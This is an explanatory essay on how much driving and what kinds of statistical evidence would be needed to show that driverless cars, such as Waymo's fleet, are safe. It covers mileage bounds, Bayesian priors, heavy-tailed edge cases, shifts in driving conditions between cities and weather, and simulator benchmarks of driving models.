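In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, an email exchange among safety engineers in April 2016, Bishop (2016) read from the RAND graph that about 1 million miles could show that driverless cars crash no more often than human-driven ones. A fleet of 100 cars could cover that in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas replied that the miles must come "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as those of the comparable human fleet, a condition on which all these totals depend.

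"Range" is the set of situations the fleet meets, and "frequency" is each situation's share of its miles, the weight p(s) in the formula for the crash rate. US interstates show why both matter. According to Driverless Future, they carried about a quarter of US mileage in 2015 but had only about 12% of fatal crashes, so their fatal crash rate per mile was about half the average. Over 275 million interstate miles, human drivers would have had only about 1.4 deaths. A company that tested only on interstates would need roughly 570 million miles to show that its cars were at least as safe there, and the result would not show how safe they were on city streets.

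Squair, another engineer in the exchange, wrote that he would personally be comfortable after a couple of months of realistic road trials. In two months, RAND's nonstop fleet of 100 cars would drive about 3.7 million miles. If no injuries occurred, that distance would nearly be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers, but it would be only about 1% of the distance needed to show the same for deaths.

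A later blog post, *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, argues that RAND set the wrong goal. Regulators license teenagers after a basic test, without proof that they drive better than average, and take the license away if their record turns out badly. A robotaxi company could similarly start with a small trial and withdraw its cars if they crashed too often, so it would only have to show that they were unlikely to be much worse than human drivers.

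Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that such a goal could take fewer miles. With their formula, a fleet that is truly 20% safer than human drivers would need about 2.8 billion miles to show that its death rate is at most 20% above the human rate. That is a quarter of the distance needed to show that the fleet is better, but still ten times Waymo's total. So for deaths, the trial approach depends on spotting trouble early from other signs, such as less serious crashes. Driverless Future would make the standard stricter because the human average includes drunk, tired and texting drivers, and because the public wouldn't accept as many errors from a machine. Requiring half the human death rate would double the distance a fleet must drive without a death, to 550 million miles.

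Both Driverless Future and the blog post object that the cars don't stay the same. Companies update the software so often that no single version is likely to drive hundreds of millions of miles until fleets become very large. Driverless Future argues that these updates tend to lower the failure rate, because a company can learn from one crash and correct the fault in every car. But Littlewood and Strigini had warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could make the system. They saw only one way to become confident in a repair, which was to run the software for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure.

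In December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called RAND's 400-year estimate for driving 8.8 billion miles "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before it received permission to operate on a large scale, which a fleet of 100,000 cars would already have. Strigini accepted that the car and its conditions normally do change, contrary to the calculation's assumption, but he considered the calculation useful as a best case. If a company has too few miles even on that assumption, its claim is too strong.

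### Adding what engineers already know

The only evidence the zero-failure formula uses about a car is how many miles it has driven. Its developer will also have evidence from simulations, design reviews and tests of backup systems. A Bayesian analysis can combine that evidence with the driving record. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible death rates before any road testing, and updates those probabilities as the car drives more miles. But when there are few or no deaths, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a precise probability for every possible rate.

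Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. It finds the lowest confidence in a safety claim that is consistent with the evidence and a few stated prior beliefs. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues applied it to Kalra and Paddock's example, assuming an unchanged vehicle with a constant death rate. The calculation has four steps:

1. The assessor sets an engineering goal, g, and states a prior confidence, θ, that the car meets it. Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 1% of the human death rate and considered a confidence of 90%.
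2. Many priors fit that statement. The method picks the one that gives the claim "no deadlier than human drivers" the least support. If there have been no deaths, this prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal, g, and the other 10% just above the human rate, H. A car only slightly worse than human drivers is the hardest kind of bad car to detect, because it has the best chance of getting through the miles without a death.
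3. Bayes' rule then updates the two probabilities. After n miles without a death, confidence in the claim is θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − H)^n].
4. Setting this equal to the required confidence, c, and solving for the distance gives, to a close approximation, n = [ln(c / (1 − c)) − ln(θ / (1 − θ))] / (H − g).

Reaching 95% confidence that the car is no deadlier than human drivers takes 69 million miles without a death if the prior confidence is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. The other rows in the table come from the same formula.

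| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is no deadlier |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An even prior gives almost the same distance as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things. In the bottom row, the assessor was already confident enough before the car had driven a mile. The exact goal matters less, as long as it is well below the human rate. If the goal were 10 times safer instead of 100, a prior confidence of 90% would require 76 million miles. But these prior beliefs cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however far the car drives.

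With a prior confidence of 90%, a single death raises the distance the same theorem requires from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under the least favorable prior, a car that meets the goal now has the lowest death rate the assessor allows. Zhao and colleagues set that rate at one death in a million billion miles, to allow for sudden hardware failures such as a burst tire. A death in such a car would be nearly impossible, so a death is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. If the lowest rate were one death in a thousand billion miles, the required distance would be about 920 million miles. After a death, the required distance therefore depends heavily on the assumed lowest rate, which is very hard to check.

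The method's usefulness also depends on whether an assessor can justify a prior confidence as high as 90%. In an extended 2020 version, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with what fraction of the systems that passed similar checks in the past turned out to be free of dangerous faults. They also suggest relying on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can check these more thoroughly than driving software trained on data.

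Backups justify high confidence only if they work when the main system fails. Butler and Finelli showed why this is hard to establish by testing. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs and always fail independently, at least two will fail together only about three times in a million million runs. But different programmers can make the same mistake, so their programs may not fail independently, and confirming that joint failures are this rare would take as much testing as confirming that any other system fails this rarely. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that finding evidence for strong enough prior beliefs "remains an unsolved problem".

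## Why can hundreds of millions of miles miss dangerous situations?

The mileage calculations so far count failures regardless of cause. Ten crashes could come from one recurring fault or from ten unrelated faults, and the crash rate would be the same. But engineers improve a car largely by fixing the faults they find, and a fix prevents many crashes if the fault would have kept recurring but almost none if it would rarely have recurred.

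Engineers speak of a heavy tail when very many kinds of event are each rare but together common enough to matter. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explained the problem with two imaginary systems in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop. Both meet an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles on average:

- The 100-kind system has 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once per 100 million miles.
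- The 100,000-kind system has 100,000 kinds, each arising once per 100 billion miles.

In a billion miles of testing, each system meets about 1,000 surprises. The system with 100 kinds of surprise meets each kind about 10 times. If surprises arrive at random, the chance of missing a given kind is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers have almost certainly seen them all. If every fix works, the surprises stop. The system with 100,000 kinds meets only about 1% of them, nearly all just once. After its engineers fix everything they saw, about 99,000 kinds remain, and the average distance between surprises has risen from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

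If each kind of surprise occurs once every M miles on average, then after m miles of driving and fixing, the surprise rate falls to e^(−m/M) of its original value. The rate would halve after 69 million miles for the system with 100 kinds of surprise, and after 69 billion miles for the system with 100,000 kinds. After 271.3 million miles, Waymo's current rider-only total, the first system's rate would have fallen by 93% and the second's by 0.3%.

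The roads, weather and traffic don't change in this example. Past driving can miss most kinds of dangerous situations because there are so many. The old rate is still a good forecast as long as conditions stay the same. Without any fixes, the 100,000-kind system would meet about another 1,000 surprises in its next billion miles. But about 99% of them would be of kinds nobody had seen, so engineers couldn't prepare for them individually or say which would become more common if conditions changed.

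Meeting every kind at least once takes even longer. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this as the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to get one of each coupon. By that reasoning, the 100-kind system would need to drive about 760 million miles for a 95% chance of meeting every kind. The 100,000-kind system would need about 1.45 trillion miles, roughly half the total that people in the United States drove in 2013.

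### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers don't know in advance how many kinds of surprise their system has, but repeats give them a clue. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) puts the question in terms of an urn of colored balls. After drawing some of them, what is the chance that the next ball has a color that hasn't come up yet? The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives a simple answer. For surprises it is

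chance that the next surprise is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of surprises so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why, imagine moving each surprise in turn to the end of the record. It would have been new at that point only if its kind appeared nowhere else, and that is true of exactly f₁ of the n surprises.

| Miles driven | System | Surprises (n) | Kinds seen once (f₁) | Estimated chance that the next is new |
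|---|---|---|---|---|
| 271.3 million | 100 kinds | 271 | 18 | 6.6% |
| 271.3 million | 100,000 kinds | 271 | about 271 | 99.7% |
| 1 billion | 100 kinds | 1,000 | almost certainly 0 | about 0% |
| 1 billion | 100,000 kinds | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |

The table shows average results, before any fixes. Two systems with identical failure rates look completely different once someone sorts the failures by kind.

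The estimate assumes that every surprise is drawn independently from the same fixed mix, so it can't cover a new city or a new winter. Surprises may not be independent even in familiar conditions. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that strange-looking pedestrians tend to appear together, for example at Halloween. If a fleet has trouble with 40 people in the same inflatable costume on one night, the record will contain one kind of surprise 40 times, and the estimated chance of meeting a new kind will be too low.

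The estimate can also mislead a developer who checks it every week and stops testing the first time it looks good, because some good results will be due to luck. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks. They also extended it to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use in a known way. They tried the method on simulated data and records of AI coding agents, so it has not yet been shown to work on cars. They note that no amount of testing fixed in advance is enough for every system, because the unseen share can stay near 100% when rare situations together make up enough of real use.

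The answer also depends on what counts as a kind of situation. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted 1,533 short recordings from wearable motion sensors in two ways. Sorting by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, and a larger share of the recordings then fell into kinds with few examples. Likewise, "pedestrian at night" will soon be familiar to a driverless fleet, but "child in a yellow raincoat under red lights" may always be new. Li and colleagues suggest a practical rule of calling a failure new if the existing fixes wouldn't have handled it. That rule suits Koopman's example well because his argument is about what fixing achieves.

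According to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the car industry's ISO 21448 standard has developers reduce unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains, and presumes they can do this before deployment. But the system with 100,000 kinds of surprises would need about 230 billion miles of driving and fixing to remove 90% of them.

### What the missing situations look like

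Koopman defines an edge case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as something rare or missing in the training data, whether or not people find it unusual. Suppose a developer has collected data on dry days and on rainy days. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls between the two, and the car might treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both, so the data give the car no basis for a response. In either case, the obvious remedy is to collect data in the missing conditions.

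That remedy helps less with events that are part of ordinary driving but too rare to appear in the data. For example, spilled oil or sand can make a road slippery on a dry day. Koopman compares this with studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets. With jackpot odds of 1 in 292 million, the sample has only a 0.3% chance of including a winner, so someone relying on it would probably conclude that jackpots don't exist.

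Familiar things can also combine in unfamiliar ways. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the post of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If a construction worker is holding a pole with a stop sign on it, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". People, poles and stop signs are all in the training data, but the right action depends on how they are combined.

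Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. If each condition were present on 1% of miles, independently of the others, all four would occur together on average once every 100 million miles. But ice and low sun are both more common in winter, so the combination could be much more frequent. Some rare combinations are not a problem. A car that already slows down on ice and watches for pedestrians may handle this one without special design work, in which case Koopman, Kane and Black would not call it an edge case.

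Koopman goes further in his essay, saying that any mistake by the car, equipment faults aside, means it met an edge case. This attributes all other errors to edge cases by definition, so it isn't evidence that rare situations cause most crashes. A car might also make mistakes in ordinary situations, such as following other vehicles too closely on a familiar road.

### The curse of rarity

Even a single, known kind of danger is hard to learn from if it is rare enough. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this problem. Engineers train a neural network by repeatedly showing it a batch of examples and adjusting its settings slightly to improve the results. If one example in a million shows a child running out from behind a bus, a batch of 1,000 examples has only a 0.1% chance of including one.

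Liu and Feng consider the case where ordinary examples change the network's settings in directions that cancel out on average. The network learns nothing about the rare event from those examples, but they still add noise. For a one-in-a-million event, leaving them out would reduce the variance of the calculated change by a factor of at least a million. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. An event that is ten times rarer makes the variance ten times larger.

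Methods for training on unbalanced data can usually handle up to about 1,000 common examples for each rare one. In driving, the ratio often exceeds a million to one. Improving the system makes the shortage of rare examples worse, because a safer car gets into fewer dangerous situations to learn from. The same shortage affects testing, as the mileage totals in the previous section show.

Rarity alone makes learning hard, as Liu and Feng say in arguing that whether the distribution has a long tail "is not essential" to this problem. The number of kinds of danger still affects what engineers can do about it. They can stage a rare danger on a track, simulate it, or give it extra weight in training, but only once they know about it. The 100-kind system's surprises are also very rare, yet its engineers would soon have a complete list to work from.

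Another argument for expecting a long list is the number of ways a car's parts can interact. The blog post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* imagines a car with 100 subsystems in which any six can interact to cause a failure. It counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places for a failure. There are actually about 1.2 billion different groups of six, still far too many to check one by one. But as a commenter on the post replied, a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely. Crash rates depend on how often each situation comes up and how badly the car handles it, and a count of combinations doesn't measure either.

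Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured how often a new photograph lies inside the region that the training photographs enclose. When they described each photograph from a large collection by 10 numbers taken from a trained network, 90% of the new ones lay inside. With 30 numbers, only 1% did. A street scene takes far more than 30 numbers to describe, so in this geometric sense nearly every scene a car meets is outside its past data. But image recognition still works well, which means being outside the past data is a poor predictor of failure.

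### How good is the evidence for a heavy tail?

Koopman's 2018 slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and the evidence since then is suggestive but indirect. Some of it is about how vehicles move. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) predicted each vehicle's acceleration from its recent movements and compared the prediction with what the vehicle did. If the errors followed a bell curve, fewer than one in a million would exceed five standard deviations. Errors that large were, on average, about 71,000 times as common as the bell curve implied. A power law, in which the probability of an error falls much more slowly as its size increases, closely fitted the errors for both human and automated driving.

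The factor of 71,000 may be too high. Relative to a standard bell curve, it implies that about 4% of errors were beyond five standard deviations, which is the maximum mathematically possible if the standard deviations are correct. The prediction model therefore probably underestimated the ordinary variation in some of the data. More importantly, the study measured the size of deviations but didn't count their causes. Very hard braking could be far more common than a bell curve suggests and still have only a few familiar causes.

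Unusual scenes are rare in Waymo's own data. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare and challenging situations. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers then cut that to about 0.03% of the total. At the same rate, 271.3 million miles would contain about 80,000 miles of such driving, so Waymo's cars have driven through plenty of unusual scenes in general. Xu and colleagues sorted the scenes into 11 groups, such as construction zones, cyclists and debris, with one group for "others". The dataset doesn't measure how many different fixes these scenes would take, so the 11 groups could contain dozens of separate problems or tens of thousands.

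Littlewood and Strigini discussed large software systems in which many of the faults were so rare that fixing any one of them made almost no difference. Driving software may well have a similar pattern. If an operator published how many kinds of failure its cars had met once, twice, three times and so on, anyone could check this by calculating the Good-Turing estimate. None of these studies reports those counts for a driverless fleet.

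### Is there a limit to the harm?

*What's Hard About Long Tails?* begins with an imaginary fire insurer whose largest losses are so large, relative to how rare they are, that its average loss is infinite. Preventing the moderately large fires would not save it. Commenters objected that no insurer can lose more than the total value of its policies. The author agreed that severity usually has a limit, and said that long tails mostly cause trouble because there are so many rare events.

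The harm from a single crash is also limited, since it can only hurt the people in and around the vehicles. This rules out an infinite average loss, but Koopman's example doesn't depend on one, because all 100,000 kinds of surprise could be equally bad. The limit is less reassuring for a common-cause failure, which can make many cars crash at once. The post's author gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that one faulty software deployment ruined in about 45 minutes in 2012.

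### Can one fix cover many situations?

Koopman's example assumes that each fix removes one kind of surprise. But if a car hits a person in a yellow raincoat and the developer responds by training it to recognize people in any clothing, that fix also prevents many other collisions. The next table divides the 100,000 kinds of surprise into families of equal size and assumes that encountering one kind leads to a fix for its whole family.

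| Kinds that each fix covers | Reduction in surprises after a billion miles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% |

The argument therefore depends on how well the system generalizes. If each fix covers a thousand kinds of situations, the system with 100,000 kinds behaves like the one with 100. Liu and Feng see promise in large models trained on language and images, which may be able to reason about scenes missing from driving data, though they also make things up. Koopman is more doubtful. He warns that retraining may fail to correct even a known problem, particularly when a single network learns to drive directly from sensor data, because engineers can't easily tell which examples would fix it.

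Waymo's record is some evidence that its system generalizes. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars must have met many situations that were new to them, and the overall rate of injury crashes includes any that happened there. But the rate in those situations could be much higher than the average. If they made up 1% of the miles, Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be consistent with a rate of up to 67 per million in them. That is about 18 times the average human benchmark, although human drivers presumably also do worse than their average in unfamiliar situations.

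### People meet new situations too

A person who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years covers half a million miles. A situation that arises once per 100 million miles is therefore new to almost every driver who meets it, and the human crash rate already reflects how well people handle such situations. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, which at 25 mph is less than 2,500 miles.

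Koopman thinks people handle unfamiliar situations partly by noticing when something is odd. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down without knowing why. The dog was standing on its hind legs because it was straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. If he had driven between them, his car would have caught the leash and dragged the dog. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a summary of a 2018 paper, he concludes that a self-driving car also needs to detect when it is facing a surprise. It can then slow down, stop or ask remote staff for help, even if nobody has trained it for that situation.

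People are also bad at spotting rare hazards. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalyzed experiments in which licensed drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second and decided whether each showed a hazard. Drivers who received full feedback on their answers missed hazards at least twice as often when 4% of the clips contained one as when 50% did, even among the quarter of hazards that other drivers had rated most dangerous. The experiments were small, with 16 people in most of them, and in one where 10% or 1% of clips contained hazards, the effect for the most dangerous quarter wasn't statistically significant. It is also easier to be careless when watching clips than when driving. A neural network can also miss a hazard that appeared only a few times in its training data, although, unlike a person, it doesn't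 become inattentive during a quiet hour.

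## What happens to a crash rate when driving conditions change?

A fleet can be dangerous in rare conditions and still have a low crash rate, because it drives few miles in them. If those conditions become common, its crash rate can rise steeply even though the cars drive as before. In an invented example, an automated system crashes 0.5 times per million ordinary miles and 50 times per million unusual miles, such as those on ice. Human drivers crash 3 times per million ordinary miles and 6 times per million unusual ones.

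| Unusual miles | System's crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | System compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 82% lower |
| 1% | 1.00 | 3.03 | 67% lower |
| 5.4% | 3.2 | 3.2 | about equal |
| 10% | 5.45 | 3.30 | 65% higher |

When 0.1% of miles are unusual, the system crashes 82% less often than human drivers, the same as Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes. When 10% are unusual, it crashes more often than they do. The human crash rate barely changes because people are only twice as likely to crash on an unusual mile as on an ordinary one, while the system is 100 times as likely.

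The two rates are equal when the system's extra crashes on unusual miles cancel out the crashes it avoids on ordinary ones. The system has 2.5 fewer crashes than people per million ordinary miles and 44 more per million unusual miles, so the rates are equal when unusual miles make up 2.5 / (2.5 + 44), or about 5.4%, of the total. The ranking can reverse only if the system is worse than people in the unusual conditions. If it crashed fewer than 6 times per million unusual miles, it would have a lower crash rate than people on any mix of miles.

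The higher crash rate on unusual miles might not show up in the old record. Ten million miles at the first mix contain only 10,000 unusual miles, on which the system would average half a crash. The chance of no crash there is e^(−0.5), or 61%. By the rule of three, a clean record over 10,000 miles rules out only rates above about 300 crashes per million miles. A record as long as Waymo's 271.3 million miles would contain about 14 crashes on unusual miles, enough to put the rate there between roughly 28 and 87 per million. But an analyst would see this only after sorting both the crashes and the miles by condition, because the overall rate would still be 0.55 per million.

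### Correcting for a known change

If an operator knows how its mix of driving will change, it can reweight the old record. Each old crash in situation s counts as

p_new(s) / p_old(s)

crashes, where p_old(s) and p_new(s) are the old and new shares of miles in that situation. Adding up the weighted crashes and dividing by the old mileage gives an estimate of the new crash rate.

In the invented example, unusual miles go from 0.1% to 10% of driving, so each crash on an unusual mile counts as 100. Each crash on an ordinary mile counts as 0.9. Suppose the ten-million-mile record has 5 ordinary crashes, which is the average. The estimate then depends almost entirely on luck:

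| Unusual crashes in the old record | Chance | Estimated new rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 30% | 10.45 |
| 2 | 8% | 20.45 |

The true new rate is 5.45. The estimates would average to this rate over many such records, but no single record gives an estimate close to it. The most likely estimate, 0.45, is also the most misleading, because it makes the system seem likely to get safer. The weight of 100 magnifies the sampling error as well as the crash count.

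Reweighting works well for the human benchmark because people drive many miles in nearly every district. But it still needs mileage figures for each condition, which is why Waymo can adjust the benchmark for location but not for time of day. Reweighting also assumes that the crash rate within each situation stays the same. If "rain" means drizzle in the old city and tropical storms in the new one, the reweighted rate will be wrong even though the weights are correct.

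If the fleet has never driven in a situation, p_old(s) is zero and the weight is undefined, so an analyst has to assume a crash rate or find other evidence. In *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) propose a deliberately cautious starting value. They divide driving into classes and set the failure probability for each class at 1/(2 + t), where t is the number of tests passed without a failure. They multiply this by the class's share of driving, then update the shares when cars move to a new city.

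Suppose a system has passed 998 tests on dry roads and none on snow, and it moves to a city where 5% of its driving tasks are on snow. The formula gives a failure probability of 1/1,000 on dry roads and 1/2 on snow, so snow accounts for 96% of the estimated risk. After 98 successful snow tests, the estimate for snow falls to 1/100. The value of 1/2 is only an assumption, and nobody would expect a car to fail on half of all snowy roads. But it helps the operator see that snow should be tested next, which an average from dry roads would not reveal.

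### Did Waymo's crash rate carry over between cities?

We can test forecasts on real roads by leaving out one of Waymo's five measured cities at a time and predicting its injury crashes from the other four. One forecast assumes that Waymo's cars will have the same injury crash rate per mile as in the other cities. Another assumes that their rate will be lower than local human drivers' by the same percentage as in the other cities. The counts below come from Waymo's rounded rates.

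| City left out | Forecast from crashes per mile | Forecast from percentage advantage | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 67 | 28 | 52 |
| San Francisco | 56 | 149 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 41 | 24 | 58 |
| Austin | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 6 | 10 | 7 |

The crash rate was fairly similar across the five cities. If the true injury rate were the same in all of them, chance alone would produce differences this large about 18% of the time. The rates for airbag crashes were even closer together. Los Angeles had noticeably more injury crashes than expected from the other cities' rates, but with five cities, one is likely to stand out by chance.

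The percentage advantage carried over much less well. The other four cities together had 85% fewer injury crashes than their benchmarks. At that percentage, Los Angeles would have had 24 injury crashes instead of 58. The uncertain San Francisco benchmark may explain part of the difference. Still, these figures suggest that a fleet's advantage is likely to be smaller in a city where people already crash less, even if the fleet drives just as well there.

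Waymo chose where and when to launch, so the five cities aren't a random sample. None of them gets much snow, and the newer cities have had newer software, which could hide the effect of harder streets. Waymo makes a narrower argument, that good results after launch build confidence in the process it uses to approve each release. That is a reasonable argument for expecting similar results in similar cities, but it is weaker for conditions in which the process has never been tested on public roads.

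### Setting an insurance price for a new city

Insurers have to set a price before a fleet starts driving, so they can't wait for a local record. In the June 2026 preprint *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang tried to work out how much an insurer can learn from a fleet's record in other cities. Jang used 648 crashes in four cities that Waymo reported to NHTSA from June 2025 to April 2026, and estimated that the cars drove 116 million miles in those cities over that period.

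The starting point is a standard insurance formula, which blends a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, where Z = m / (m + K)

Here m is the city's mileage. K increases with the noise in city rates and decreases as the true differences between cities grow. Jang's figures imply a K of about 56 million miles, the mileage at which a city's own record would get half the weight.

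| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate per million miles | Weight on own rate (Z) | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These rates are much higher than Waymo's injury rates because they include minor contacts. In about 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. These rates are also about ten times the rate of liability claims, so an insurer would need claims data to set an actual price.

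Much of the apparent 3.5-fold difference in crash rates between cities probably comes from how Jang estimated the mileage. Jang divided the total according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven by December 2025. That assigns too many miles to Phoenix, where Waymo has driven for longest, and too few to cities where it was growing quickly. Waymo's later totals imply that in the first half of 2026, Phoenix had about 26% of the four cities' miles, not the 40% Jang assumed, and Austin had 11%, not 6%. With the early-2026 shares, the crash rates would be about 4.5 in Phoenix, 5.0 in Los Angeles, 5.7 in Austin and 7.0 in San Francisco. Those shares may not fit the earlier months exactly, but they suggest that the cities' crash rates are closer than the table implies.

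To forecast the crash rate in a city with no record, Jang trained a neural network to measure how similar cities are. It used data on roads, population, land use and fatal crashes for 5,239 small areas. It found Boston similar to San Francisco, and Denver similar to Austin and Phoenix. The forecasts were very uncertain. The top of the 95% range was about 19 times the bottom for Denver, 58 times for Boston and 250 times for Miami. The forecast levels aren't comparable with the rates in the table because they leave out the effect of the software version.

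A little local driving data would change these forecasts a lot. If a fleet drove its first million miles in Miami without a crash, the middle estimate would fall by more than half. If it had three crashes in those miles, the estimate would triple.

Jang also predicted the crash rate in each of the four cities from the other three. A single average rate for every city did much worse than models that let cities differ, though about two thirds of the average's poor score came from Phoenix, where the mileage is most doubtful. The similarity measure did no better than treating every new city as equally similar to the old ones. In simulations where similarity did matter, Jang needed about twelve cities for an 80% chance of detecting that the similarity measure beat a simpler one. So there isn't yet good evidence that an insurer can tell which old city best predicts a new one.

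### Tests in unfamiliar cities

Researchers can test a driving model in a place it wasn't trained for, which a robotaxi company would avoid doing with passengers. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate human drivers in Boston and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its goal in 42% of nine-second scenarios. A model trained the same way on Singapore drivers reached its goal in only 55%, so most of the failures weren't due to the change of city. Both models were trained on 3,200 scenarios, far too few for good driving.

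Wang and colleagues then trained the Boston model on Singapore's map. Copies of the model drove all the cars and were rewarded for reaching their goals and penalized for hitting something or leaving the road. Another penalty helped keep them close to the human driving they had learned in Boston. The model was given no examples of people driving in Singapore, but its success rate rose to between 87% and 94%. The share of scenarios in which the car left the road and failed to reach its goal fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and the share with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

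The same amount of practice in Boston helped much less, so the improvement came largely from learning the new roads. In the reverse test, a model trained in Singapore initially kept to the left in Boston and caused a head-on collision. Practice on Boston's map cut its failure rate from 63% to 14%. These results show that a model can drive badly in a new city without preparation, but that preparing it may take fairly little effort. They cover only planning, because the simulation gave the model the positions of nearby cars and roads directly, which ruled out camera errors.

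A new city's appearance can also make objects harder for a model to detect. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings from Singapore and tested them on recordings from Boston. They used an image generator to make extra training pictures with Singapore's road layouts and Boston's look. Adding these pictures raised a model's object-detection score from 10.2 to 13.1 out of 100. When the generator worked from descriptions of Singapore instead, the score rose only to 11.2. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on matching Boston's appearance, although the score remained low either way.

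### Weather and unfamiliar events

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, added severe artificial fog and snow to recorded camera images and checked whether the paths that driving models planned would have led to a collision. For the five models with comparable clear-weather figures, fog multiplied the collision rate by 1.1 to 3.3, and snow by 2.9 to 6.3. One model's rate rose from 0.29% of planned paths in clear weather to 0.32% in fog and 0.97% in snow. Reweighting a crash rate for weather therefore requires separate categories for fog and snow rather than a single category for bad weather.

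Fang and colleagues also tried adjusting the models as they ran, making small corrections based on the difference between where a model expected the car to be and where it went. On average, this removed 23% of the increase in collisions in fog and 20% in snow. The tests used artificial snow added to pictures, so they left out much of what makes snow dangerous, such as slipping tires. The models also didn't control the recorded car, so they never had to recover from their own mistakes.

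*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven models on 100 pairs of routes in a simulator where the models controlled the car. The routes in each pair had the same location and traffic but differed in one way, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. Real crash records can't isolate a single change like this. The average success rate was 22.8% lower on the changed routes. Among the four strongest models, the combined score for driving quality and success fell by 54% on routes that called for new behavior, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road.

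Some failures had little to do with perception. One model received the exact position of every object from the simulator and still lost 70% of its score when vehicles or hay bales blocked the road. A hand-written rule-based system with the same kind of information succeeded on 95% of the changed routes, so almost all of them were passable. The models had apparently learned responses to particular layouts without learning that a car needs free space ahead.

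Better training can narrow this gap. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a model trained partly on situations its own driving had led to. On the familiar routes, it did about as well as SimLingo, one of the seven models, but its success rate on the changed routes was 11 percentage points higher. It slowed and stopped at blocked roads even though its training had not included that exact situation.

These are all research models, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results apply directly to real roads. Waymo's cars also have more sensors, far more driving data and remote staff to help them, so the tests provide little evidence of how often a Waymo would crash in snow. They do show that a model's performance in familiar conditions is a poor guide to how much that performance will drop in new ones. PlanT 2.0 did best of the seven on familiar routes, but its performance dropped the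 most, and it fell behind a model it had beaten.

### Slower changes

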